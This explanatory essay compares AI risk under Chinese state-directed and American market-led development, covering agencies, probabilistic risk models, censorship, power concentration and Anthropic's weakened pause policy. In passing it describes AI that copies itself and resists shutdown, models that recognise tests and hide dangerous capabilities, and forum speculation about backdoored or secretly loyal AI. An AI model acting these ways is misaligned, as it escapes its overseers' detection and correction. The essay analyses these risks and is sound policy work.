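# Whether state-directed AI development in China carries different risks from market-led development in the United States

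## What is being compared

China and the United States are the two leading centres of artificial intelligence (AI) development. Writers on technology policy commonly call Chinese AI state-directed and American AI market-led, and they disagree about whether this difference makes one country's AI more dangerous than the other's. Some think a government with few checks on its power will push a risky technology further than a market would. Others think companies racing one another for revenue are the greater danger. Still others doubt the labels, because officials and firms depend on each other in both countries.

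This section compares how China and the United States develop general-purpose AI, meaning computer models that learn from very large amounts of data and can write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Frontier AI* means the most capable of these models at a given time.

### Developers and state bodies

Five companies build most of the leading American models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held in June 2026, when investors valued them at $852 billion and $965 billion respectively, according to *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of industrial policy in China and the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues.

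Three of China's main AI developers are large internet companies. Alibaba sells cloud computing and publishes the Qwen models, Tencent runs the messaging platform WeChat, and ByteDance runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are younger companies that specialise in AI models. According to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, DeepSeek began as a little-known start-up connected to a hedge fund, High-Flyer.

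Chinese developers tend to release *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Jernite and colleagues counted 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The count excludes developers that sell access to a model but keep its parameters private, as the leading American companies mostly do.

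More actors are involved on the Chinese government's side. After the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, the policy analyst Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, mapped the bodies that an American delegation might meet. He describes a mix of government ministries and Communist Party commissions in which the Party holds the real political power, and outlines the main roles as follows.

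| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Main regulator of online content, data and AI; writes and enforces most of the binding rules |
| TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC; drafts technical standards for AI safety and security |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads "AI+", the plan to spread AI through the economy |
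| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on scientific strategy and funds large national projects |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Handles industrial uses, industry standards, testing and certification |
| Ministry of Public Security | The police ministry; handles the law-enforcement side of regulation |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence service; takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |
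| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads AI diplomacy |
| Ministry of Commerce | Handles export controls |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Association of existing research bodies, which China set up in place of a single AI safety institute |

Some of this is inference. For instance, the leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan does not know how well the coordination works. The Ministry of Commerce has recently gained influence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that in October 2026 the ministry proposed adding AI technologies to the list of goods and know-how that need permission for export.

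State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commissions (SASACs) hold the government's stakes in companies and influence those companies as a shareholder would. Under a policy called *military-civil fusion*, Chinese leaders want civilian firms, universities and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to share technology, people and facilities.

American authority over AI is scattered too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine agencies and offices with some part in governing frontier AI, including the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. It finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or making decisions about their release.

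### State direction as a matter of degree

The labels draw heavily on the legal scholar Bradford's 2023 essay *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, which is about regulation of the whole digital economy. She called the American model market-driven because it is based on trust in free speech, innovation and a limited role for government. She called the Chinese model state-driven because the government wanted both technological dominance and control over what citizens say to each other. The European Union had a third, rights-driven model. Her terms describe how governments regulate, but who decides what to build matters more when comparing risks.

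In *state-directed development*, government plans, money, ownership or orders decide much of what is built and how fast. In *market-led development*, private firms and investors decide what to build, in pursuit of revenue. These are two ends of a scale, and no large country sits at either end. Bradford herself said in an interview in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The Battle for the Soul of the Digital Economy* (2023) that even the United States never had a purely market-driven model. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) argues that the usual picture of top-down Chinese control gives too little weight to the choices of other actors.

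A government can also be heavily involved in one of funding, ownership and orders but not the others. It may forbid a company to release a product without owning any part of it, or fund a company without directing its engineering. One way China does the second is through *government guidance funds*, investment funds that central or local governments set up to steer public and private capital into chosen industries. Harvard's D3 Institute puts their number at over 2,000.

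Positions also change over time. The Carnegie Endowment divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into a permissive period of heavy investment, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020, and a loosening after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Since early 2025 the signals have been mixed. *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (Zhang, 2026) discussed Chinese state investment in DeepSeek while Americans were debating whether their own government should invest in leading AI firms.

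### Four kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A country's *risk profile* is then the list of harms that its AI development may cause, with the likelihood and size of each. Two countries can have very different risk profiles but the same total risk.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and human autonomy. A different classification is more useful for comparing two rival powers, because some of the most serious risks depend on what governments themselves do with the technology.

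- *Loss of control*: an AI system acts outside human direction in a way that people cannot readily stop. An example would be a system that copies itself to outside computers and resists attempts to shut it down.
- *Misuse*: people use an AI system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a biological weapon.
- *Military escalation*: AI in weapons, intelligence or command makes a war more likely, or makes an existing one larger. Officers may trust a false warning, or have too few minutes to check it.
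- *Concentration of power*: a government, a company or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over other people, through surveillance, censorship, or the replacement of soldiers and officials who might have refused an order.

The last two kinds don't require a malfunction. A surveillance system that correctly identifies every protester is working as its owner intended, and it would score perfectly on a test of the model's reliability.

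The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and in official use it includes the security of the political order. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* points out that Chinese authorities treat politically sensitive content as an AI safety problem, alongside cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. A count of Chinese "AI safety" rules therefore includes censorship rules as well as rules meant to prevent catastrophe, and some of the censorship rules add to the fourth kind of harm.

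### How a serious harm comes about

For an AI system to cause a serious harm of a given kind, three things have to happen. A dangerous capability has to exist: somebody builds or obtains a model that can, say, find and exploit software flaws unaided. The safeguards have to fail, whether these are training that teaches the model to refuse, limits on who may use it, or barriers between the model and the internet. And nobody catches the failure in time to prevent the damage. The chance of serious harm over some period, such as ten years, is the product:

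chance of harm = (capability is reached) × (safeguards fail) × (failure is not caught in time)

Here are two imaginary systems of AI development. The numbers are invented and stand for no country.

| | Capability reached | Safeguards fail | Not caught in time | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| System B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.024 |

Systems A and B both carry a 2.4% chance of harm, so the risk is equal if the harm would be equally large, but their weak points differ. System A is likely to reach the dangerous capability and depends on good safeguards. System B is less likely to reach it and has poorer safeguards, but people there notice trouble sooner.

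If the safeguards in both systems get worse by ten percentage points, the chance of harm doubles to 0.048 in System A but rises only to 0.032 in System B. If failures are instead caught ten percentage points less often, the chance of harm rises to 0.032 in System A and 0.036 in System B, making B more dangerous. Neither a single ranking of the two systems nor a policy that prescribed the same remedy for both would account for this difference.

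Many developers publish a *safety framework*, which states the dangerous capabilities they watch for and what should happen when one appears. Governments write such documents too. A *system card* is a developer's published report on one model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Safety frameworks and system cards provide evidence mainly about the first two factors. Evidence about the third comes from monitoring, incident reports, journalism, court cases and the treatment of employees who speak up.

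### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying these probabilities is exact only if each is conditional on the ones before it. That means using the chance that safeguards fail *given* that the capability exists, and the chance that nobody catches the failure *given* that the capability exists and safeguards have failed. In practice, people estimate these probabilities separately and multiply them as if they were unrelated.

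Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how misleading this can be with an example of ten safety techniques, each with a one in ten chance of failing, where harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is one in ten billion. If all ten always fail in the same circumstances, it is one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai also compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend, and tentatively concluded that many of the ways these techniques can fail are common to several of them.

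The same arithmetic applies to System A. Suppose somebody measured the failure rates separately and found 0.1 for the safeguards and 0.3 for the monitoring. If the monitoring always fails when the safeguards do, the chance of harm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, more than three times the original figure.

Several things can affect both factors. A hurried release leaves less time to build safeguards and set up monitoring. Dung and Mai discuss the "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe. The higher this tax, the stronger the temptation to go ahead without safeguards, and an organisation that does so will probably skimp on monitoring too. Capability can also affect both factors. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability may go unnoticed before release. Catching a failure early can also lower the first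 factor, because it may lead people to slow down.

### From one model to a whole country

Laboratory tests can show whether an individual model explains how to make a poison or tries to get around a shutdown command. A national system of AI development includes many models, the companies that train them, the armed forces and police that use them, and the regulators, courts and journalists who may find out what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that risks arise from a model's interactions with people, organisations and institutions as well as from the model itself. A model that performs badly in a safety test may do little damage where few people can misuse it and someone monitors its use.

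The number of developers also matters. If a country has five developers, each with an independent 2.4% chance of causing a serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.976⁵, or about 11%. A country with four careless developers is not safe even if a fifth is careful.

Risk also crosses borders. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it on American computers, which makes it unclear which national system the resulting danger should be attributed to. Specialists use the term *marginal risk* for the danger that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model somewhat behind the frontier may fail every safety test and still add little risk if the same people can already get a more capable one.

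### What a comparison of two countries cannot isolate

If Chinese developers publish less about their safety tests than American ones do, state direction is only one possible explanation. Under state direction, firms may tell officials things that they do not tell the public. But the difference could also come from resources, since a company with less money employs fewer safety researchers, and one that cannot buy enough advanced chips may use its computing power to make its models more capable rather than to test them. A developer behind the frontier may also assume that others have already run into the worst surprises. And one-party rule gives firms political reasons for silence, whether or not the state decides what they build.

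China and the United States differ in state direction of AI, but also in wealth, access to chips, distance from the frontier and political regime. These other differences could also affect the risks, which would make them *confounders*. With only two countries to compare, researchers cannot hold the other differences constant, and so cannot tell which factor caused a difference in risk.

Political regime is the hardest factor to separate because people so often confuse it with state direction. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a state-directed programme in a democracy, and an authoritarian government can leave an industry largely to private investors.

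Comparing periods of tighter and looser control within China is of limited help in isolating the effects of control, because other conditions changed too, even though the Party stayed in power. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history, until 2025 the leadership tightened control when the economy was strong and Chinese AI seemed to have caught up, and loosened it when both looked weak. The loosening after 2022 coincided with poor growth, the shock of ChatGPT and new American limits on chip exports. A change in the safety of Chinese models over those years could have come from the loosening or from any of these other factors.

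Researchers can study particular mechanisms without comparing national averages. For example, an official's order that brings a release forward would be evidence about state direction, and a competitor's launch that cuts a testing period short would be evidence about market pressure. Such evidence shows that a pressure exists and roughly how it works, but seldom how much of a country's total risk it accounts for.

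## The view that state direction makes Chinese AI more dangerous

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, May 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that the danger of AI accidents was greater in China than anywhere else. The article opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The superpowers were then preoccupied with nuclear war, but the worst nuclear catastrophe of the era came from a flawed reactor, mistakes by its operators and a government that handled the crisis badly.

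Drexel and Kelley feared something similar from AI, mostly harm that nobody intends, such as automated trading systems that crash a market by reacting to one another, or a cyberattack that spreads far beyond its target. They argue that China's leaders accept a good deal of risk to get fast results, and that censorship keeps accidents out of public memory, so there is little pressure for better safety. They also argue that officials hide problems from their superiors, which makes the problems worse, and that doctors, journalists and engineers who raise the alarm have no protection.

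Drexel and Kelley granted that disasters can happen anywhere, and that the United States ran a high risk of serious failures because it was pioneering AI. They also said that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, so their claim was a forecast based on how China had handled other technologies and emergencies.

Drexel repeated the forecast with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They defined a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest levels of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. By that definition, the same technical failure can be a catastrophe in one country and a lesser emergency in another, depending on how well the government copes. Part of the claim about China therefore concerns crisis management and would hold even if Chinese engineers were as careful as American ones.

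### Speed and the appetite for risk

The Chinese government aims to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley put its investment at tens of billions of dollars a year. They also reported that nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with only 35% of Americans in an Ipsos survey published in 2022. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said she was worried about what lay behind this optimism, including a loose safety culture and news media that teach people little about past failures, rather than the optimism alone.

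The most general argument for this view is that a challenger tends to take bigger risks than the leading country, because it has more to gain from a gamble and no lead to protect. Chinese policy fits this fairly well. Singer and Sheehan found in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that the leadership has tended to loosen control when China looked weak.

But if being behind is what makes a country reckless, state direction is not the cause. A private company that is losing to its competitors has the same reason to take risks, and the American government would too if China took the lead. China's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 is also evidence that its government is not always in a hurry.

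Some of Drexel and Kelley's examples illustrate state direction better than others. Mao's Great Leap Forward was a state-ordered attempt to industrialise quickly, and it ended in famine. He Jiankui, the scientist who produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, worked in secret and later went to prison. Nobody in government had told him to hurry, though his case may show that Chinese science rewarded daring and lacked oversight.

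Drexel and Kelley answered the objection that China's accidents ought to be smaller because it trails the United States in the most capable models. They argued that developers can steal, copy or modify advanced models, and may strip out the safety features in the process. In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, goes further and argues that analysts should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, whatever their distance from the frontier. A model that can run a cyberattack without human help is a threat even if an American model could run a better one.

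Remler's standard makes sense for a government deciding what to defend itself against. It is less useful for comparing the two countries, because by the same standard the more capable American models are at least as threatening if their safeguards fail. His report is also about danger to American national security, so a Chinese model that makes the PLA stronger counts as a risk even when it works perfectly and nobody has been careless.

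### Accidents that nobody hears about

Drexel and Kelley called the effect of censorship "disaster amnesia". They argued that in the United States, a serious accident gets heavy coverage that alarms the public, and legislators or companies tighten the rules. Their example was a train derailment in Ohio in February 2023, after which state legislators worked on new safety regulations. In China, the government limits coverage to protect itself from criticism. The public cannot demand changes after an accident it has barely heard of, and business owners who expect no consequences take less care.

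Censorship limits what the public learns, and the leadership can also be poorly informed because officials who report bad news risk their careers. Drexel and Kelley cite the concealment of SARS in 2002 and the first weeks of COVID-19, among other cases.

A little reluctance among officials to pass on warnings can stop most of them from getting through. Suppose a warning from an AI laboratory has to pass through five officials before it reaches someone who can stop the project. If each official passes it on 90% of the time, it arrives in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If each passes it on 70% of the time, it arrives in only 17%. If a journalist also has an even chance of independently finding and publishing the story, the warning gets through in 58% of cases, even with the more reluctant officials. Outside scrutiny helps most where internal reporting is worst, and Drexel and Kelley think China is weak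 in both.

The historical evidence for this view is limited because its proponents chose cases that went badly, most of them from public health and heavy industry. A fair test would also count the warnings that Chinese officials passed on and the ones that companies and agencies in democracies suppressed.

The premise about domestic critics is more out of date than the others. In the 2023 interview, Kelley said that relatively few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI, and Drexel thought that those who wrote about AI safety seemed peripheral. A year later, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it remained tied up with geopolitical competition. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the creation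 of CnAISDA. Leading Chinese experts therefore now discuss severe risks and have an organisation for doing so. That helps if the leadership listens to them, but it does little for an engineer whose warning the leadership would rather not hear, because the engineer still has no free press to turn to.

### Rulers misled by their own machines

In *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) warn that AI may mislead autocrats about public opinion. A ruler without free elections has trouble finding out what people think, since criticism is risky. Software that analyzes millions of messages appeals to such a ruler because it seems to show him what people think without the political risks of open debate. But it learns from data that fear has already distorted, so it may confirm what he and his officials already believed.

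Suppose that 40 of every 100 people dislike a policy and one in four of them says so online, while the other 60 all post approval. A system that reads the posts finds 10 complaints among 70, or 14%. The government concludes that the policy is popular and punishes some of the critics. The next year only one in ten of the unhappy people dares to complain, and the system finds 4 complaints among 64 posts, or about 6%. To the government, discontent appears to have fallen by more than half, although just as many people dislike the policy.

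Democracies use biased systems too, but Farrell and colleagues argue that people in democracies can notice the bias and object. If a hiring algorithm turns down members of one racial group, they can protest or seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the leaders may not see the bias, and only they can correct it.

The argument bears on war because a ruler who misreads his own population may misread a foreign government in the same way. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, found Chinese defence experts worrying that AI would make military crises harder for Beijing to control. This suggests that some unwelcome analysis does get written in China, though it may not change decisions. The strength of the argument also depends on how much leaders rely on such software. The Party has older ways of learning about discontent, including its own members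 in workplaces and neighbourhoods, though those members have reasons to report what their superiors want to hear.

### Whose safety the rules protect

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argued in July 2025 that parts of what the Chinese state calls AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". He disagreed with some Western researchers, who see the growing number of official Chinese documents on AI safety as a sign that China and the United States increasingly worry about the same things.

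Colville's main evidence was a CAC standard that lists 31 safety risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The accompanying sample test questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Western researchers had welcomed an AI safety pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Ten of those companies had also contributed to this standard. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Two named no programmes and praised the government's efforts instead. The third recommended some but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives.

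Colville gives good evidence that a model can pass Chinese safety tests *because* it helps the government control what people read, but weaker evidence that political testing displaces work on accidents and misuse. He notes that some of the 31 risks match international standards, and a company can test a model both for forbidden opinions and for help with making weapons. Remler goes further and calls the whole Chinese governance framework an instrument of political control. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, countries now compete over the definition of AI risk. If so, an American definition of safety isn't neutral either, although that does not make censorship harmless.

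Drexel's emphasis has since shifted towards political values. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), written after he moved to the Hudson Institute, he warns that cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems could spread authoritarian norms abroad. He still thinks that American companies give ethics and safety much more attention than Chinese ones do, but he calls the American efforts "often only window dressing". He also says that American AI may already weaken democracy more than it strengthens it, for example through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation.

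### Power that nobody could take back

The argument from concentrated power applies even without accidents or errors. Governments have always needed soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to keep records, and dictators have fallen when these people refused. A state that could do the same work with AI would depend less on anyone's consent. Remler writes that AI surveillance already allows control of 1.4 billion people at a scale that no human bureaucracy could match. If such a state also had the most capable AI in the world, foreign rivals could not force it out either, and it might stay in power indefinitely.

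The claim that AI could entrench an autocratic regime seems to conflict with *Spirals of Delusion*, which argues that AI weakens an autocrat by misleading him. Both could be true, since a regime may be badly informed and still impossible to remove.

Tomás B. (2025) questioned the comparison behind this fear in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss risks from advanced AI. He supposed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, will serve the national interest of whichever great power controls it. He then asked why so many people assume the world would be better off if the American government controlled it rather than the Chinese Communist Party.

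Erich Grunewald argues that censorship would make the world less likely to hear of reckless decisions or early accidents in China. He adds that the United States has voters, courts, a free press and non-profit organisations, any of which might stop someone who tried to seize power with an early AGI.

Other participants doubted that these checks would survive. One argued that any group controlling an AI far more capable than people would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its country, and the checks would then stop working. Another thought that earlier American administrations might have kept to democratic habits out of inertia, but that the current one was much more willing to push the limits of what is allowed. Two discussed how a company's chief executive might act alone through a hidden backdoor, or order AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. A plot among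 many employees seemed unlikely to succeed because somebody would talk. One commenter pointed out that Americans tend to regard their values as universal, which might make an American AGI more likely to impose a single order on the world.

These are forum comments, and nobody in the thread had evidence about how a government with AGI would behave. But they help clarify when the American advantage applies. Courts, elections and journalists can interrupt a seizure of power while the plotters still need other people's help. Once someone has an overwhelming lead, the constitution they used to live under may not matter much. The United States is therefore safer in this respect only as long as its institutions can constrain both the president and the heads of the AI companies.

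The comparison also depends on values. The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* judges such a future mainly by people's welfare, and finds some common objections to Party rule less decisive over the very long term than they seem. It adds that this future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

### State direction or one-party rule

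Most of these premises are about one-party rule rather than state direction. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* places China's industrial policy in the same tradition as those of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan, which also channelled long-term capital into strategic industries. Japan did so with competitive elections and a free press, so a ministry that pushed an industry to grow too fast could not keep a resulting accident out of the newspapers.

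| Premise | Harm it mainly concerns | What it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders push for speed and accept more risk | Loss of control, misuse | State direction, and being behind | Chinese officials repeatedly delay important releases on safety grounds |
| The public forgets accidents | Loss of control, misuse | One-party rule | Chinese media report a serious AI failure at length, and the rules change as a result |
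| Officials hide failures from their superiors | All four, because it delays the response | Mostly one-party rule, though any hierarchy has the problem | News of AI failures reaches national leaders as fast in China as in the United States |
| AI confirms a ruler's errors | Military escalation | One-party rule, and reliance on AI for advice | Leaders drop favoured policies because AI analysis shows them failing |
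| Safety rules put the Party first | Concentration of power | One-party rule, working through state control of releases | Regulators block a politically obedient model because it is dangerous in other ways |
| The state entrenches itself for good | Concentration of power | One-party rule; state direction makes it easier | Chinese companies or courts successfully refuse to give the state control of a powerful model |

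Only the premise about speed depends mainly on state direction. If private investors made every decision about what to build, Chinese engineers would still have no free press to turn to, and the Party would still censor the models. Private ownership would not necessarily stop the Party from obtaining the most capable AI either. Remler argues that Chinese law and politics make it impossible for a company to refuse when the Party asks for help. A government-run AI project in the United States would be state-directed but would not have most of these problems, although secrecy could recreate some of them by keeping out journalists and courts.

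### What the argument recommends

In 2023 Drexel and Kelley recommended limiting the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, promoting global safety standards, and monitoring advanced AI laboratories for signs of danger. They also urged American companies and the US government to improve their own safety work. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), Drexel went much further, concluding that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority. He called China's poor safety culture probably the largest source of catastrophic AI risk that the two powers could influence, and he doubted that Beijing would cooperate. He also advised Washington to talk less about risk when promoting American AI abroad. By June 2026 he thought neither country was likely to gain a lasting, decisive lead, because Chinese developers were usually only months behind.

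Critics object to how such arguments are used. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists Drexel and Kelley's article among works that invoke an arms race with China to justify abandoning long-established ways of setting acceptable risk. This charge is hard to reconcile with their call for better American safety work, but it fits some others who invoke a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes AI companies promoting the idea of a race because it serves their interests. In January 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win the "AI War". The companies' motives don't make the argument about China false. But if fear of a Chinese accident leads them to cut back on testing in order to stay ahead, an accident in America becomes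 more likely.

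## The view that market competition makes American AI more dangerous

Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese AI at the Brookings Institution, thinks the United States and China want different things from the technology. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), a New York Times podcast interview, he said that American companies are betting enormous sums on AGI. Chinese developers also want better models, but they and their government put more effort into making AI cheap to run and building it into robots and everyday services. He thinks the American belief in an all-out race "is driving a kind of recklessness" at home.

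Chan's main evidence that Beijing isn't sprinting for AGI is its response when the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Chinese AI companies badly wanted the chips, but the Chinese government declined them because it did not want to depend on American suppliers. Chan reasons that a government sprinting for AGI would have bought as many as it could. However, a government that wants its own chip industry first might be planning to sprint later. Chan still sees China as a potential danger, and he would keep the existing American limits on chip exports because he worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

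*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, takes a harsher view, accusing technology executives and White House officials of using a supposed Chinese threat to justify unregulated development that most Americans distrust.

The general argument has four premises: dangerous capabilities appear first in American models, investors and rivals reward speed, no binding federal rule can stop a company from training a model, and companies abandon voluntary promises when keeping them would mean falling behind.

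### Ahead and in a hurry

Good evidence supports the premise about capabilities, at least for cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would need impractical amounts of computing power, according to an Axios article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

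Chan estimates that Chinese models are three to nine months behind American ones. The leading developer faces each new danger first, so it can't learn from other developers' accidents. But Chinese developers face the same dangers within months. The American lead also depends on money and chips, so a government-run programme with the same resources would probably reach dangerous capabilities first too.

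Commercial pressure has grown as the companies turn to public investors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, noted in *AI #195* that Anthropic's shares were going on public sale that day, 19 November 2026. He also listed new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had just released. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that some of its safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

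Companies may rush because an accident can cost outsiders much more than it costs the company responsible. In an invented example, three more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, and the accident would do $500 billion of damage. The testing is then worth $10 billion to society, which is 2% of $500 billion. But the owners of a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion, so the testing is worth at most $2 billion to them. If they would lose $4 billion of profit to a rival because of the delay, they do better by releasing the model immediately.

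Lawsuits can make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google. But lawsuits usually come after the injury, and a court can't collect more money than the company has.

Some of the hurry comes from rivalry between governments. Chan cited a speech in which Vice President JD Vance argued against letting safety worries slow American AI. A state-run American project would face that pressure too, so ending private competition would remove only part of the cause.

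### What Washington can stop

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more oversight of AI in September 2026. Eleven weeks later, Axios found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The leading developers had signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, but it was voluntary and left them to police themselves. Some states, including California, have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks.

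The US government does have some power over the companies, though. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a successor to Mythos with added safeguards. Within days the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export-control powers to order the company to suspend it. According to the Future of Life Institute, similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

The premise about federal rules is therefore too broad. The government can quickly stop a company from distributing a model, but no federal rule sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training one. The order also came after Anthropic had built and released Fable 5, too late to prevent any harm that might have happened inside the company.

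### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of whether voluntary promises hold. The first version, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes that version's commitment to temporarily pause training if "our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

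The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The second version widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which involve models that could do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams in sensitive fields:

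- Anthropic has a significant lead. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it still has the lead.
- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can already make that argument. Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a close rival pushes ahead without good safeguards, which is the situation that critics of competition fear most. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

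Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. The list and reports give outsiders more information about the company's decisions, but they don't replace a commitment to stop.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new policy:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon.
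- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone.

A government laboratory would have the same trouble with testing. The other reasons have more to do with competition and weak regulation, and Anthropic cited both in a statement that Firstpost quotes.

In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened. So Anthropic weakened its promise because it *expected* competitive pressure to make the promise harmful.

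If one AI company pauses alone, the overall risk of disaster could rise or fall, depending on how the pause affects its rivals. Suppose that a careful company and its rival each have a 3% chance of causing a disaster with their next model, and that a pause would cut the careful company's chance to 1%. The chance of at least one disaster is 5.9% if neither company pauses and 4.0% if only the careful one does. The pause therefore reduces the overall risk unless it raises the rival's chance from 3% to about 5%, which might happen if the careful company lost its influence over the rest of the industry. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

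Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought it better for Anthropic to be open about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. The old pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. They worried, however, that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

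The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. This is strong evidence that voluntary promises are fragile in a competitive industry, but it is not evidence that Chinese companies are more careful. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had no published safety frameworks to weaken, and the institute's reviewers gave all three lower overall scores than the four American companies.

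### The pauses of 2026

American companies did hold back some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic announced its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The table also lists a later delay at Anthropic.

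| Company | What it held back | When | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
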